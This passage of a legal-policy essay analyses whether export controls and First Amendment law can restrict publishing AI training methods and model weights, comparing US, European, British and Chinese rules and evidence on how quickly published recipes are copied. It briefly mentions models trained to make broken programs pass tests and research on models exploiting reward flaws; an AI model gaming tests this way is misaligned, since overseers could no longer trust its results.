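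Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, relies on this difference. People use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The Third Circuit's test also supports this view, since most people who download weights want to run them.

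One argument for protecting model weights is based on what they contain. An essay in Lawfare calls language models "models of expressive activity" and argues that they have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech because of how developers make them and what they make them from, though it concedes that the point is contestable. But something can be made from speech without being speech. One example is a table, compiled from books, of how often each English word follows another, though a court might well protect a linguist who published it to support a theory.

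Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead that selecting training data, setting a model's goals and shaping its guardrails are editorial decisions like those the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media feeds. He adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. His argument is about a model's outputs, but a company could extend it to weights, because people cannot run the model privately without them.

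The editorial argument is stronger for some models than for others. A developer who trains a model to defend a particular political philosophy has made recognisable editorial choices. It is harder to find a message in a model trained by reinforcement learning to make broken programs pass their tests.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between the two sides. It argues that if ChatGPT tells a user that Paul is the best Beatle, the answer is not well understood as one person communicating with another, because everyone at OpenAI may disagree with it. But the essay also rejects the view that the First Amendment has no bearing on weights and outputs.

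This middle position seems the most convincing. A laboratory that posts weights so that other researchers can study how the model represents ideas is using them to communicate scientific results, and it would have a respectable case even under the Third Circuit's test. A company that posts the same weights so that customers can run a chatbot would have a weaker one. Even if weights are only a product, the government could not freely base licences on a model's opinions. In a 2011 case about pharmacy records, the Supreme Court assumed that the data were a "mere commodity" and still struck down a law that restricted their sale in order to suppress a disfavoured message. A rule that denied licences to models critical of the President would fail for the same reason, but a rule based on a model's ability to design weapons would be easier to defend.

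### Vagle's proposal

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (October 2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech. He argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway, without waiting for courts to settle the question.

The older cases suggest protections that a statute could include. It could define the dangerous capabilities that justify refusing a licence, set a short deadline for the decision, and treat a missed deadline as approval. To stop a release, officials would have to go to court and prove the danger, showing classified evidence to the judge in private if necessary.

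The existing export system falls far short of these safeguards. It uses is-informed letters, and a licence decision takes about two months on average. ECRA also exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. After the Anthropic order, a company would have good reason to want the safeguards even if weights turn out not to be speech.

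The government would lose some speed and secrecy, but its licensing system would be much less likely to be struck down if a court later decided that weights are speech. Copying the licensing systems for aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* points to as tested models for AI, would leave this risk in place because nobody claims those products are speech.

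Good procedures alone would not make a licence requirement for papers lawful, however. *Freedman* concerned films that the state could lawfully ban if they proved obscene. The government also needs a lawful ground for refusing a licence, and it would rarely have one for a paper on a general training method. Vagle's approach is therefore most useful for weights, where a lawful ground is easiest to imagine.

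### The Berman Amendment

Congress has protected the international exchange of information more directly in sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal basis for most US sanctions, lets the President restrict dealings with foreign countries and people after declaring a national emergency. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994, forbids the President to use that power to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials". These include books, films, artworks and news feeds in any format.

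In 2020 federal judges relied on the amendment when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, because the app carried its users' videos and other informational materials. The Treasury, however, reads the amendment as covering only material that already exists, so sending a finished training paper to a reader in Tehran would qualify, but writing a new one at her request might not. The amendment also doesn't protect some material that export-control law already restricted.

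The Berman Amendment does not bind BIS under ECRA, because it limits only the powers that IEEPA grants. Congress passed ECRA in 2018 as a separate statute with its own grant of authority, and did not include an equivalent limit. Before then, an exporter could at least argue that the amendment applied, because an earlier export statute had lapsed and presidents had used IEEPA to keep the EAR in force for years. Legion LegalTech raised the amendment in its suit over the Anthropic order, but Lutnick's letter had relied on ECRA.

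The EAR's exclusion for published information is less secure than the Berman Amendment, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes them as parallel protections for free access to information. Only Congress can repeal the amendment, but BIS wrote the exclusion, section 734.7, and can rewrite it, as it did for gun files. If BIS did the same for training methods, a laboratory could not invoke the Berman Amendment and would have to rely on the First Amendment.

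## Do other countries' export rules reach published methods?

A US licence requirement for publishing training methods would achieve little if a laboratory in Paris, London or Hangzhou could post the same methods freely. European and British law, like US law, generally do not restrict published methods. China has proposed a similar exclusion, but its rules can require a laboratory to notify the government before an open release.

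### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to align their lists of controlled military and dual-use items. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Russia and most EU countries, but not China. It is not a treaty. Members agree on the lists by consensus, then each writes the entries into its own law and decides its own licence applications. Consensus has been harder to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

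The dual-use list has a General Technology Note, whose rule on "required" technology also appears in the EAR. In the version that Global Affairs Canada reproduces, the note ends by exempting "basic scientific research", technology "in the public domain", and whatever an applicant must disclose to seek a patent. A companion note on software also excludes software in the public domain.

"In the public domain" means available without restrictions on further dissemination, nearly the same wording as section 734.7 of the EAR. The definition adds that copyright doesn't count as a restriction, which BIS said only in its explanation of the US rule.

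No Wassenaar entry describes a general method of training language models, so the exclusions currently have little effect in this field. If members added one, the note would exempt any method that became public, unless they also changed the note.

### The European and British versions

Regulation 2021/821 applies the Wassenaar list directly in all EU countries. The EU (2025) control list, which follows the Wassenaar list of December 2024, contains the technology notes and their exclusions. The EU's summary of the changes lists none to the general notes. Great Britain has kept an older EU regulation since Brexit, with the same exclusions. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks each entry that comes from Wassenaar with a W.

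The European wording protects less unpublished research than the American wording. The EU exempts basic scientific research, which it defines as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". BIS's test for fundamental research is instead whether the researchers are free to publish. Suppose university groups in Michigan and Lyon are each designing a faster AI chip and plan to publish everything. The Michigan group can email its unpublished results to a colleague in Shanghai. The Lyon group may need a licence to do the same if its results match an entry on the EU's control list, because its work has a practical aim.

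It can be hard to tell whether research falls under an export-control entry. Aalto University's *Subcategory E*, a guide for researchers in Finland, warns that innovative research does not fit easily under existing entries. The EU has issued a recommendation to help research organisations, but national authorities still decide on licences, so researchers in Lyon and Helsinki could get different answers.

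The difference does not matter for most AI training methods, because European technology controls mainly cover information needed for listed items. Separate rules cover unlisted items for certain weapons and military uses. European law also has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule, so a laboratory in Paris can show an unpublished training method to a Chinese employee in its own office without making an export.

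European law is also less clear about whether an author needs permission to publish controlled technology for the first time. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, reasoning that the research had a practical aim and that its methods were not yet public. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence, without deciding whether he had needed one.

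Under the EAR, Fouchier could have relied on the provision for manuscripts submitted for publication, but a European researcher writing about a listed technology has no equivalent. If the EU listed a training method, a government following the Dutch reasoning could demand a licence before a paper on it was published, though not afterwards.

Section 8 of Britain's Export Control Act 2002 bars ministers from using export orders to regulate ordinary scientific communication, or to regulate making information public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. In the United States, BIS can rewrite its own exclusion for published information, but a British minister would have to satisfy section 8 or persuade Parliament to change it.

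The EU regulation is more lenient than the EAR on assistance to weapons programmes. Its licence requirement for technical assistance does not apply to help that consists of passing on public information or basic research. Section 744.6 of the EAR has no such exception for weapons or military intelligence. A French engineer who only explains published papers to a foreign missile laboratory could be outside the EU's dual-use rules, though sanctions or arms law might still stop her. An American doing the same would need a licence. The EU exception would not cover the French engineer if she also repaired the laboratory's training runs, because that is more than passing on information.

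### China's catalogue

China controls technology exports through a catalogue that its commerce and science ministries have revised several times since 2001. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad, and they need a licence for restricted ones.

In August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business, the ministries added several AI-related technologies to the restricted list, including speech synthesis, interactive voice interfaces, and content recommendation based on user data. Restricting recommendation technology gave Beijing a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

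China's commerce and science ministries proposed a much larger expansion on 16 October 2026 and invited comments until 15 November. *Announcement No. 48 of 2026* lists 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, describes the thresholds for a large model's core technology. The draft restricts it if any one of these is true:

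- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank in the global top ten

Separately, the draft restricts a model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and prohibits exporting one trained on "core data", the most sensitive class. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, says in its commentary *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* that these rules apply to models of any size.

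Exporting a model means moving the technology itself. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) explained that the controls would cover installing a restricted model on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of it through an API, a website or an app. A Brazilian hospital group could send questions to a restricted Chinese model without a licence, but the developer would need one to install the model on the hospital group's servers. The Biden administration's rule on model weights made the same distinction.

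### Published work under the Chinese draft

China's draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar means.

China's Ministry of Commerce promises an automatic licence for new open-source releases of restricted AI technology, so an exporter can go ahead almost as soon as it reports the release. Posting a controlled training recipe would therefore still be an export that needs the government's permission, even though that permission is routine. BIS usually reads the EAR as requiring no permission for such a posting.

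DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of Rong's examples, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size threshold, but it ranks in the global top ten. DeepSeek has already published the full weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify them, so the draft would not restrict those weights. ERNIE 5.0, another of Rong's examples, is a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters and would stay restricted. If its developer, Baidu, decided to open the model, Baidu could presumably obtain the automatic licence, and the published version would then fall under the exclusion.

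One part of the system has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a technology on the draft list, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered before completing open releases and overseas licensing that month. They probably did so because an open-source licence permits use abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. Exporters must give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price on the registration form, which suits a sale better than a file anyone can download.

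It is less clear what an author must do before posting a paper about a restricted method. The exclusion covers papers only if they are already public, and the ministry's list of cases for automatic licences includes open-sourcing but not papers. The author could argue that a paper needs no registration because it transfers no ownership and licenses nothing. But the ministry can issue a notice requiring registration in other cases, and the final catalogue may be worded differently.

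It is also unclear whether automatic approval would extend to prohibited technology. The draft would prohibit exports of methods for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. A lawyer quoted by Yuyuan Tantian says that prohibited technologies cannot be exported, so a Chinese laboratory would be unwise to assume that it could open-source such a method just by reporting it.

The registration system gives officials advance notice of important releases, which BIS lacks, and they could later turn automatic approval into a real review. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported that officials had been discussing limits on foreign access since June 2026, including the option of keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft is far milder than that option.

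### Restrictions on people

China has also restricted researchers' movements. In September 2026 it introduced border rules that let it stop citizens from leaving if they break the law in ways that threaten national or industrial security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The report's headline also mentions violations of technology-export rules.

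A stricter practice applies to leading AI researchers in China, even those not suspected of anything. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), a Slovenian report, says that founders of promising start-ups, senior researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and managers need Beijing's permission to go abroad, even for short private trips. The requirement now also covers their spouses and children.

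By restricting where Chinese citizens may go, these measures make it harder for people abroad to hire a paper's author or ask what the paper left out, though they can still read the paper itself. The American deemed-export rule is aimed at similar unwritten knowledge, but it restricts what a company may tell a foreign employee.

China also worries about companies that leave with their technology. Manus, which made a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. Rong thinks the case strongly influenced the new controls. Beijing was trying to stop an American company from buying Manus's private technology, which is a very different concern from restricting access to published research.

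### A recipe first published in Hangzhou

In January 2025, DeepSeek posted a paper describing how it had trained R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It released the weights at the same time. The method uses reinforcement learning with simple reward code, which might check the final answer to a mathematics question. The model attempts each question many times, and training strengthens the attempts that beat the group's average. Each attempt's "advantage" is

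A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's score, m is the group's mean score and s is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and a right answer scores 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Anyone who has read the formula can explain it to someone else.

BIS would struggle to find any basis for controlling this paper. The EAR cover items of US origin and items located in the United States. Chinese researchers wrote the paper in China, so it isn't of US origin. A copy on a computer in California would meet the location test, but the EAR exclude it because the paper is published.

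Foreign technology can also become subject to the EAR if it contains enough *controlled* American technology. R1 built on earlier American research, including reinforcement learning algorithms. Those algorithms had been published too, so they don't count toward that amount.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a "direct product" is the immediate product of a technology or piece of software. The government might invoke the rule because DeepSeek trained its models on chips that Nvidia designed in the United States. But a chip is the immediate product of chipmaking technology, while a paper about an experiment run on that chip is at least one step removed. BIS wrote a special product rule to reach model weights in 2025 but has since removed it. The remaining rule for advanced computing covers chips and related items, not training methods. Even if some product rule did fit, the exclusion for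 published information would still apply, regardless of where someone wrote the information.

DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel. It posted V4-Pro's weights on Hugging Face, a site run by an American company. If BIS narrowed the definition of "published", it could perhaps order Hugging Face to stop offering the weights to foreigners. Chinese sites could still offer them, and Americans would have lost an easy source of a model that the rest of the world still had.

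The US government can also put pressure on a foreign laboratory by restricting the chips it buys or adding it to the Entity List. Neither measure stops the laboratory from posting papers or anyone else from reading them.

### What a multilateral control would need

To control a published method jointly, Wassenaar's members would have to add an entry for it and amend the General Technology Note, and Russia would have to consent to both changes. Even a narrower change can take years. In 2013, members agreed to control intrusion software while keeping the exclusion for public information. Security researchers objected that the entries would obstruct ordinary defensive work, and members amended them in 2017. BIS did not issue its own rule until 2021.

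A smaller group of countries could adopt controls without Russia, as the United States and several allies did for quantum computing in 2024. That approach suits machines that only a few countries can build. But a training method can spread from a single public copy, so every country with a capable laboratory would have to take part, including China.

Each country would also have to act before publication, because a control imposed afterwards could not keep the method secret. Authors would need to submit papers for approval, and officials would need to recognise important methods quickly. China's registration system is the closest existing model for software releases. An American version would have to satisfy the First Amendment, and a British one would have to meet the necessity test in section 8.

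Chinese laboratories would lose something valuable if they ended open releases. CGTN, a Chinese state media outlet, puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, though that counts copies, not users. BOFIT (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, reports that many Chinese developers keep their models open to attract more users. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, links China's open AI strategy to its industrial dominance. A government that sees those benefits would want a great deal in return for ending open releases.

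China's draft and the American rule on weights both used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, so the two governments might agree on what counts as a very large model. Both measures also exempted published work. However, a size threshold would do little to control a method like R1's, because a laboratory can try the method on a small model.

Governments seem more likely to agree on a narrow and plainly dangerous subject. China proposes to prohibit exports of AI methods for generating malicious code, and Wassenaar's members already control some technology for developing intrusion software. The governments could start there, but they would still have to decide whether a security researcher may publish an attack so that others can defend against it.

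## Would narrowing the exclusions keep training methods from spreading?

Narrowing the exclusions could delay the spread of an unpublished training method that other laboratories would struggle to discover. It would do little to slow the spread of methods that are already public or that several groups are close to discovering themselves. The length of any delay depends on how much a competent group can do with an incomplete paper, and researchers have produced useful evidence on this since 2025.

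### What other groups did with published recipes

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's paper on R1 explained the algorithm and the rewards but left out the training data and the configurations for both main stages of training. Many groups tried to fill the gaps, often measuring their progress on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

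The easier approach was to train a smaller model to imitate R1's written solutions. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, and it scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME. A project called Light-R1 collected about 79,000 of R1's solutions and reached 73.0 per cent with a model of the same size. Because Light-R1 needed R1's solutions, its result shows more about what people can do with a released model than with a paper.

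*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, is a better test of the recipe. The team complained that DeepSeek's report concealed key technical details. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek had also used. With the published algorithm alone, they scored about 30 on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47. They then made four changes of their own and reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, less than two months after R1's release. They published their code and data, so the next group did not have to repeat the work.

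Small experiments cost much less. DeepScaleR, a project led from Berkeley in February 2025, used about 40,000 mathematics problems and 3,800 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME score from about 29 per cent to 43. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) later tested several models, including DeepScaleR, that different groups had trained from the same starting point. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent, but the new tests found no significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR showed large, consistent gains across the benchmarks. By June 2026, *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) had reused DeepScaleR's code, problems and first-stage settings for an unrelated experiment.

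These results are all in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and the models are small by current standards. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of work by asking AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The agents had at most 96 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for each paper. The best agent succeeded on 41 per cent of papers with released code, data and weights, and on 27 per cent of those that lacked only the weights. For papers without released code, the best rate was 15 per cent.

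Missing code therefore seems to slow copying considerably, although papers without code may also be harder to reproduce for other reasons. The rates are probably low estimates, because none of the four agents used one of the strongest models now available and failed attempts used only 29 per cent of their computing budget on average. Human researchers did better in an earlier effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, reproducing 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code.

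Laboratories already hold back some of what a new control would cover. *DORA* (2026) describes a faster system for reinforcement learning but keeps the code confidential, while maintaining that the idea is clear enough to reproduce. A rival could probably copy a simple change to an algorithm within weeks of reading about it. A large training system debugged over years would take much longer to copy. A control on its code could preserve that lead if the company did not already keep the code secret for commercial reasons.

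### What happened to encryption

In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict encryption software that people could easily copy. American companies could generally export mass-market software only with weak encryption, often with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

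Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The following year, PGP's supporters exported the source code of a new version as printed books, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. Programmers outside the United States also wrote their own encryption software. SSLeay, an Australian library, became the basis of OpenSSL, which websites around the world still use. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption.

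The controls did affect people who used whatever encryption came with their browser. Many foreign customers received the weak version and never replaced it, which presumably helped American intelligence agencies, though public records don't show how much. Many web servers also kept supporting this export-grade encryption after the policy ended, and in 2015 security researchers found that attackers could force some connections to fall back to it.

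That experience is discouraging for a control on training methods. The encryption rules worked best on people who did not look for something better, but the laboratories that would use an advanced training method employ experts who read the relevant papers. However, PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a government has more chance of restricting the chips.

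### The available designs

The proposals act at different moments, and some would need a new law:

| Design | When it acts | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| AI exception to section 734.7 | When someone posts or shares the method | BIS could write it under ECRA |
| Review before publication | Before a paper or model appears | None needed if voluntary; a compulsory system would need new rules or a statute |
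| Ordinary classification | When the government produces or controls the information | An executive order of 2009 |
| "Restricted data" for AI | From the moment of discovery | A new act of Congress |
| Invention Secrecy Act | After a patent application | The existing act, from 1951 |
| Grant conditions | When an agency funds research | Agencies' existing funding powers |
| Limits on expert help | When an American assists a foreign user | Section 744.6; a proposed bill would go further |
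| Limits on computing power | When someone supplies chips for large-scale training | BIS's chip rules, including section 744.24 |

### An AI exception to "published"

BIS could add a paragraph to section 734.7 that keeps certain AI training material subject to the EAR even after someone posts it. BIS would also have to add a control list entry covering the material, because it would otherwise be EAR99 and most foreign readers could receive it without a licence.

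If BIS copied the rule for non-standard encryption, a laboratory would email the government a link to its code and then publish it. BIS would learn what people were releasing but wouldn't prevent any of it. The gun-file rule is much stricter, and an AI version might cover runnable scripts and weights but not papers. It could slow copying by groups that lack the skill or time to write the code themselves. The *DAPO* team had both, and better AI agents will help weaker groups write the code too.

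The exception would also be hard to write. One of *DAPO*'s four changes raises the cap on how much a single training update can increase the probability of a chosen token, from 20 per cent to 28 per cent, which takes an edit to one number in the script. BIS would have to say, in terms exporters could understand, whether that edit turns a public script into a controlled item.

A narrower exception is more likely to work. It could cover complete, runnable recipes for training a model to design pathogens or build cyberweapons, which few honest researchers need to post in full. It would still not remove copies that people had already downloaded, or cover a recipe that a foreign laboratory published first.

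### Review before publication

Under a review system, an author would show a paper to the government before posting it. Officials could stop a method from becoming public only at this stage, so compulsory review would raise the constitutional problems of prior restraint.

The National Security Agency (NSA) ran a voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. In biology, an American advisory board asked two journals in December 2011 to leave the methods out of papers on altered bird flu, including Ron Fouchier's. The board changed its advice three months later, and the journals published the revised papers in full.

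The volume of AI research would be a serious obstacle. Salunkhe and colleagues began with 3,414 papers from a single conference, NeurIPS 2025. An official who read one paper each working day would need about 15 years to finish them. Officials would also have trouble telling which methods mattered. *A Sober Look* tested a set of recipes and found that most gave no meaningful improvement, so an official who trusted the originally reported results would have restricted several recipes that did not work.

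Officials would find it easier to review a few powerful models than thousands of papers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day cybersecurity review before a model's release, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). By October the administration had not published the framework for its reviews, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models were covered. Congress is also considering frontier AI bills, including the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, that would regulate domestic developers whether or not they export anything.

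### Secrecy by statute

The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. Officials can classify a training recipe that a laboratory develops for the Pentagon, but they cannot classify a private company's recipe merely because it is important.

The Atomic Energy Act, which the government used against *The Progressive*, goes further. Lawyers call the nuclear information in its "restricted data" category "born secret" because it is secret without anyone having to classify it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes the act as a precedent for AI. Under this proposal, selected agencies could classify dangerous research, and publishing it would carry penalties like those for leaking other classified information.

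The born-secrecy proposal would cover a paper before anyone posted it, including a paper from a company that never exports anything. Mark and Scher accept that Congress would have to grant the power explicitly, and that the government would have to defend it as a prior restraint. They identify enforcement as the main practical weakness. Nuclear physics has been public for decades, but few people can get the materials to build a bomb. Many more people have access to computers, so the government would find it extremely difficult to check who was obeying the secrecy rules. A student could also discover a classified method by accident and have no way to know that it was classified.

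The Invention Secrecy Act already applies to private inventions. If a defence agency decides that disclosing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. The government can renew the order each year, and a person who wilfully violates it can go to prison for up to two years. The applicant can claim compensation.

A laboratory can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent, or by posting its paper first. American law generally allows an inventor to apply up to a year after publication. In 1978 the Patent Office sent a secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, about an encryption device. It withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested.

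### Grants and expert help

A federal agency could require researchers to agree to a publication review as a condition of funding. This requirement would be easier to defend in court than a rule that applied to everyone, because researchers could refuse the money. However, the Supreme Court has held that the government cannot use a grant to control speech outside the programme it funds. The requirement would also conflict with NSDD-189, the presidential directive that protects unclassified fundamental research from such restrictions.

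Grant conditions would miss most frontier training methods, which come from companies that do not depend on research grants. The conditions would mainly restrict university groups, which share most openly and could also lose the fundamental research exclusion until they had satisfied the conditions.

Limits on expert help target the knowledge that papers omit. An engineer who had trained R1 could probably have saved the *DAPO* team weeks of work by telling them which settings mattered. Section 744.6 already restricts American help to weapons programmes and military intelligence. According to the American Action Forum, the proposed ENFORCE Act would let BIS restrict such help more widely and could, for example, require American laboratories to run security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military.

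Controlling the help a person gives a particular client is one of the more promising designs, because BIS can identify that person and the rule does not restrict what anyone publishes. But it works only while Americans know something that others do not. The *DAPO* team, for example, developed its method in Beijing and Hong Kong and then published it.

### Controlling computing power

BIS's most ambitious recent measure controls the chips that people need to use a method at scale. Before November 2026, BIS held that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, so a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in Malaysia, for example. The rule of 19 November added section 744.24 to close that gap.

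The licence requirement applies when a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from China or the other countries the section covers. A customer based elsewhere still counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

To calculate a chip's total processing performance, BIS multiplies its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is roughly 15,800. Dividing 12 million by that number gives the threshold of about 760 H100s.

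Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to "linked data centers", which share work and data as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the chips between buildings. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese customer after receiving the chips, the change of use can itself require a licence. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

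The threshold allows a great deal of research. A cluster of 760 H100s could complete DeepScaleR's whole training run in less than two hours. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the same chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶, the diffusion rule's threshold for weights. Section 744.24 therefore makes it harder for a Chinese company to use a method in the largest training runs, but does not stop the company from reading about the method or trying it on a small model.

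Published methods can weaken this control over time. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result, 760 chips can do what 1,520 did before. BIS could lower the threshold in response, but the control would then affect more ordinary customers.

The control also depends on knowing who the customer is. A Chinese company might hide behind a subsidiary, or rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. Section 744.24 does not apply to Chinese-made chips that fall outside the EAR. The United States also loosened some of its own restrictions in January 2026, when BIS began considering licences for China case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. Chips are still a far better target for controls than papers, because a government can count them and a company can use each one in only one place at a time.

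### The case against denial, and the case for some secrecy

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, and that the controls encourage other countries to stop relying on the United States. They point out that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap during three years of chip restrictions. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

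Graylin and Rosenwasser offer strong evidence that controls cannot preserve a permanent American lead. Their evidence is weaker on whether controls cause any delay, because nobody can observe how far Chinese laboratories would have got with unlimited access to American chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip restrictions were a bigger problem for his company than money. Graylin and Rosenwasser also treat a Chinese model released the day after the June order against Anthropic as a response to that order. The order may have affected the advertising, but the developer must have trained the model beforehand.

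Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". A published training method is at least as hard to take back as published weights, so by the same reasoning, controls would apply before publication or to things around the method, such as chips and expert help. This fits the reproduction evidence better than the view that controls never work. The *DAPO* team lost time because of what DeepSeek had left out, but after the team published its own recipe, there was little left to protect.

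Supporters of secrecy can cite a good precedent, in which withholding one result may have changed the course of the German nuclear programme. In 1940, physicists in the United States chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. As Mark and Scher recount, German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

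A similar case could arise in AI if a laboratory discovered how to train a small, cheap model to design dangerous pathogens while no other group was close to the same result. Chip controls would not help, because the method would need few chips. Publication would be irreversible, and a year's delay could give governments time to improve screening by companies that make DNA to order. The argument for withholding the details would be convincing even if someone else would eventually find them.

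The example of the graphite secret does not carry over to general training methods. That secret lasted because few people could make the measurement and the rival group made a mistake, whereas dozens of laboratories now test reinforcement learning methods and report their results within weeks. Even developers who worry about open models often prefer other remedies. Mishcon de Reya (2026) describes Anthropic's proposals as tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones, none of which would restrict a research paper.

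### What the restrictions would cost

Safety researchers would be among the first to suffer from a broad exception. *A Sober Look* showed that several reported improvements were illusory, which required having models to test. Researchers who study how models learn to exploit flaws in their rewards also need working recipes, because they have to produce the behaviour before they can try to prevent it. If they needed a licence to share each script with colleagues abroad, many would probably drop the collaboration or work only with their own company's models.

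Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk. For example, a company might avoid testing its model's knowledge of pathogens because the answers could contain controlled technology, which its foreign staff could not read without a licence. A new control on training methods could discourage defensive work in the same way unless BIS clearly exempted that work.

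Cybersecurity depends on shared tools too. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, many of the experts who opposed the June order use other commercial and open-source models every day to look for software weaknesses. Attackers also use such tools, so openness does some harm, but restricting American releases would affect law-abiding defenders more reliably than criminals.

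Narrowing the exclusions would also harm American science more generally. About 77 per cent of the 687 NeurIPS papers that Salunkhe and colleagues could classify came with code, so a broad control on code would disrupt the normal way of publishing in the field. According to an August 2026 article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models. The same could happen with training methods, because researchers abroad would start from the recipes they were still allowed to use.
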